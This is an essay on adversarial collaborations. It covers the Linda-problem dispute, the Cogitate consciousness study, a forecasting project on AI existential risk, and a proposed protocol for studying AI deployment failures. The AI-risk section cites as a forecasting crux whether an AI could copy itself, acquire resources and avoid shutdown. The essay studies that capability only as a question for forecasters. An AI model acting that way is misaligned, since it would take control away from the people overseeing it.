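The losing side can explain away the result of any of the five tests unless both sides have agreed beforehand on the parties, the facts and what each result would mean. Scientists with rival theories sometimes make such agreements in adversarial collaborations, where they design a study together, record what each possible result would mean, and publish the findings jointly.

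The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote a protocol for such studies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) revised it based on their own attempt and published the revised version in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) four months later acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

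Their dispute was also about a possible misunderstanding. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That's impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Later versions asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people had taken this to mean the two groups added together, as in "friends and colleagues".

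Hertwig's first alternative was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", which Kahneman thought gave people too strong a hint. They settled on "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each group of students judged only one of the three descriptions.

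| Average estimate, out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | With the original "and" | With the agreed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with one unrelated category to judge as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's follow-up, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's follow-up, with five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first study favoured Kahneman. Under the protocol, both sides should expect an inconclusive first study, and each can propose one more. The agreed wording removed the error in Hertwig's follow-up, which Kahneman said completely surprised him, but the error returned in Kahneman's follow-up. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people avoid it under some conditions, but the two still disagreed about why. A later replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic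 ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found the error again in the Linda problem and no support for Hertwig's explanation.

Kahneman couldn't dismiss Hertwig's result as the effect of a leading question because he had accepted the wording beforehand. Under the protocol, each side also names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter keeps this record, controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

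### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate study applied the method on a much larger scale. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely in a burst of activity called ignition, which especially involves the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain.

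*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions four months before the team announced its results. The full report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), describes 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Supporters of both theories helped design the study, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

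| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mostly at the back | At the front as well | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture, at the back | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the picture's duration, and none of 655 at the front showed both bursts |
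| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Areas at the back and front, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory, but an extra, exploratory one showed brief links to the front |

The equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second burst, because the same method detected both bursts in ten electrodes in visual areas, and the front of the brain responded strongly when the picture appeared. The missing synchrony is easier to attribute to limits in the measurements, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most, compared with 472 at the front.

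Supporters of integrated information theory made that excuse in a reply published with the study, saying that the results supported their theory overall and that sparse electrodes were quite possibly the reason for the failed prediction. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, which is a new auxiliary assumption that needs its own test. Their complaint that the team had relaxed the rule for choosing electrodes is fair, since the rule was part of the agreement, but Ferrante and colleagues report that a stricter selection gave similar results.

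Dehaene (2026), the main developer of workspace theory, still presented ignition as a key prediction in his lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. That is defensible, because the burst did occur when the picture appeared. But the theory still has to explain how people notice that the picture has gone.

In 2023, 124 experts objected in an open letter that the experiment hadn't tested the fundamental claims of integrated information theory, which they called pseudoscience, according to The New York Times (2025). *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* makes a milder version of this objection. It accepts that the predictions were new but considers them peripheral, since getting from either theory to a particular brain region takes many further assumptions. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that theorists could change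 the region and keep the mathematical core. Economists had faced the same problem when some supporters of the collective model decided that the failure of income pooling didn't refute the unitary model.

Ferrante and colleagues had set a pass mark for each prediction but had no formula for combining the results, so they left readers to judge the overall outcome themselves. Newer collaborations try to settle more in advance. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan experiments on monkeys and mice. They have already decided how strong the evidence must be and how they will interpret each outcome.

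### Forecasts about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%.

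Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. For each crux, they estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe about the catastrophe if it turned out to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute used these estimates to calculate how much each person expected to change their mind, and how much closer the two groups could expect their forecasts to get.

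An invented pair of forecasters shows why the second is harder to achieve:

| | Vera, who is worried | Walt, who isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if yes | 30% | 11% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if no | 10% | 1% |
| Forecast now | 20% | 2% |

They are 18 points apart now and would be 19 points apart after a yes and 9 after a no. If we take the midpoint of their estimates and give a yes a 30% chance, the expected gap is 12 points, so the answer should remove a third of their disagreement on average.

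Suppose instead that Vera and Walt had both thought a yes 30% likely. They would have started 12 points apart, with Vera at 16% and Walt at 4%, and the expected gap after the answer would still be 12 points. As long as Vera stays more worried than Walt whatever the answer, a question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Likewise, a crucial test counts only if the two accounts predict different results.

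The real questions did much worse than the invented one. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected it to close about 5% of the gap, or 1 point out of 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a study of the method's limits.

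The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about what happens this century, and answers by 2030 can reveal only part of that. People arguing about deployment failures have an advantage, because they can ask Ruth and Omar what they want and get the answers within weeks.

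The two sides may still be arguing about different things. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Whether Ruth would have moved the meeting is a factual question, but whether Omar should have a say in what her assistant does is partly a moral one, which can't be answered by interviewing people. The two sides need to separate such questions before they start.

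### Terms for a study of deployment failures

Suppose both sides agree to study 200 incidents. They would also need to agree on at least six terms, and each side has a reasonable objection to every one.

| Term | Recasting it blocks | The single-principal side could object | The multi-principal side could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of parties | Adding a party, or merging several into one, after seeing the answers | It treats every affected person as a principal | It leaves out people with no voice |
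| A fixed rule for considered intent | Saying that someone would change their mind with one more fact or another month | Some people need longer to find out what they want | Someone with little power may give way even in private |
| Assumptions declared with probabilities | Inventing an assumption to fit the result | Nobody can put an honest number on what a stranger wants | A company's allies know its motives and can choose safer numbers |
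| Incidents sampled at random | Picking the cases that suit one's own account | Users whom a system misreads often rephrase the request and never complain | Outsiders often don't know that an AI system affected them |
| Judges whom neither side chose | Deciding for oneself which options were available and which objections had reasons | Judges without technical knowledge may mistake a bug for a decision | Judges with technical knowledge may share the developers' outlook |
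| A stated result for mixed causes | Claiming every mixed case for one's own account | It gives the other side somewhere to put misreadings | An objection that would survive a perfect reading is a conflict, whatever else went wrong |

The list of parties could include everyone who gave the system instructions and everyone whose time, money, property or personal information its action affected. The judges would use contracts and company policies to label each person as a principal or an affected party. To meet the single-principal side's objection, they would report results for principals alone as well as for everyone. In the Grok case the two sets of results would probably differ, because the people in the pictures would be included only in the results for everyone. That difference would show that the two sides disagree about whose objections the explanation should cover, and more evidence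 about the incident wouldn't settle that disagreement.

The other objection is harder to meet. The judges could appoint someone to answer for a child in a photograph, though those answers would be guesses and should stay in a separate column. But they can't appoint anyone to answer for a person they haven't thought of, so a closed list will tend to miss conflicts. The multi-principal side could reasonably insist on including this limitation in the final report.

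To establish considered intent, researchers would question each party separately and twice, as with Ruth and Omar. The second ranking, after four weeks, would count unless the person said they were still undecided. Four weeks is too short for someone like the ChatGPT user with the café, who changed his mind after six months. The researchers could question a random tenth of the parties again after six months and report how many had changed their answers. Private answers protect a junior employee only if her manager never learns what she said, so the researchers would have to withhold details that could identify her.

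Before the interviews, each side would write down what it assumes about each party and how likely it thinks each assumption is. This could be modeled on *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, in which supporters of rival theories of consciousness register their predictions and compare them by an agreed Bayesian method.

Declared probabilities can be scored. Suppose the single-principal side gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 50 assumptions that a principal would have cared about an outsider, and the interviews confirm 30 of them. Its average squared error is

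$$\frac{30 \times 0.1^2 + 20 \times 0.9^2}{50} = 0.33.$$

The side would have done better to admit that it didn't know and say 0.5 every time, which would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). But vague numbers also have a drawback, since an account that relies on many separate even-chance assumptions loses support quickly. As for inside knowledge, both sides could see the same company records before choosing their numbers.

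Complaints alone would give a distorted sample of incidents, for the reasons both sides raise, so only half of the incidents could come from complaints. For the other half, the researchers could pick actions at random from the systems' logs, show them to everyone affected, and keep those that somebody objects to. This would take a lot of work, because most actions bother nobody. If one action in 50 draws an objection, finding 100 incidents would mean checking about 5,000 actions.

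The two sides could draw judges by lottery from a pool that includes engineers and people who advise tenants, patients or employees. The judges shouldn't know which side proposed which assumption. Two panels could judge the same 40 incidents separately. If the panels agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, neither side should rely on their verdicts.

For each incident, the judges would ask whether the system misread a principal, and whether somebody would still have had a reasonable objection if it had read that principal correctly. If both answers are yes, the cause is mixed, as in the version of the office case where Ruth would have preferred Friday and Omar would have objected to Friday too.

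Both sides could agree that an account wins only if at least 60% of the incidents fit it alone. If the two causes were equally common and never mixed, one of them would reach 60% of 200 incidents by chance in fewer than one in a hundred studies. Each side would also write down which claims it will drop if it loses. For example, the single-principal side might drop the claim that most failures are misreadings, while still holding that a particular failure was a misreading.

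Suppose the judges find 90 misreadings, 50 conflicts and 60 mixed cases. Neither account explains most of the incidents by itself, since misreadings alone make up 45% of the sample and conflicts alone 25%. But a misreading played a part in 150 of the 200 incidents and a conflict in 110. If a company worked only on reading its users better, somebody would still have reason to object in more than half of the incidents.
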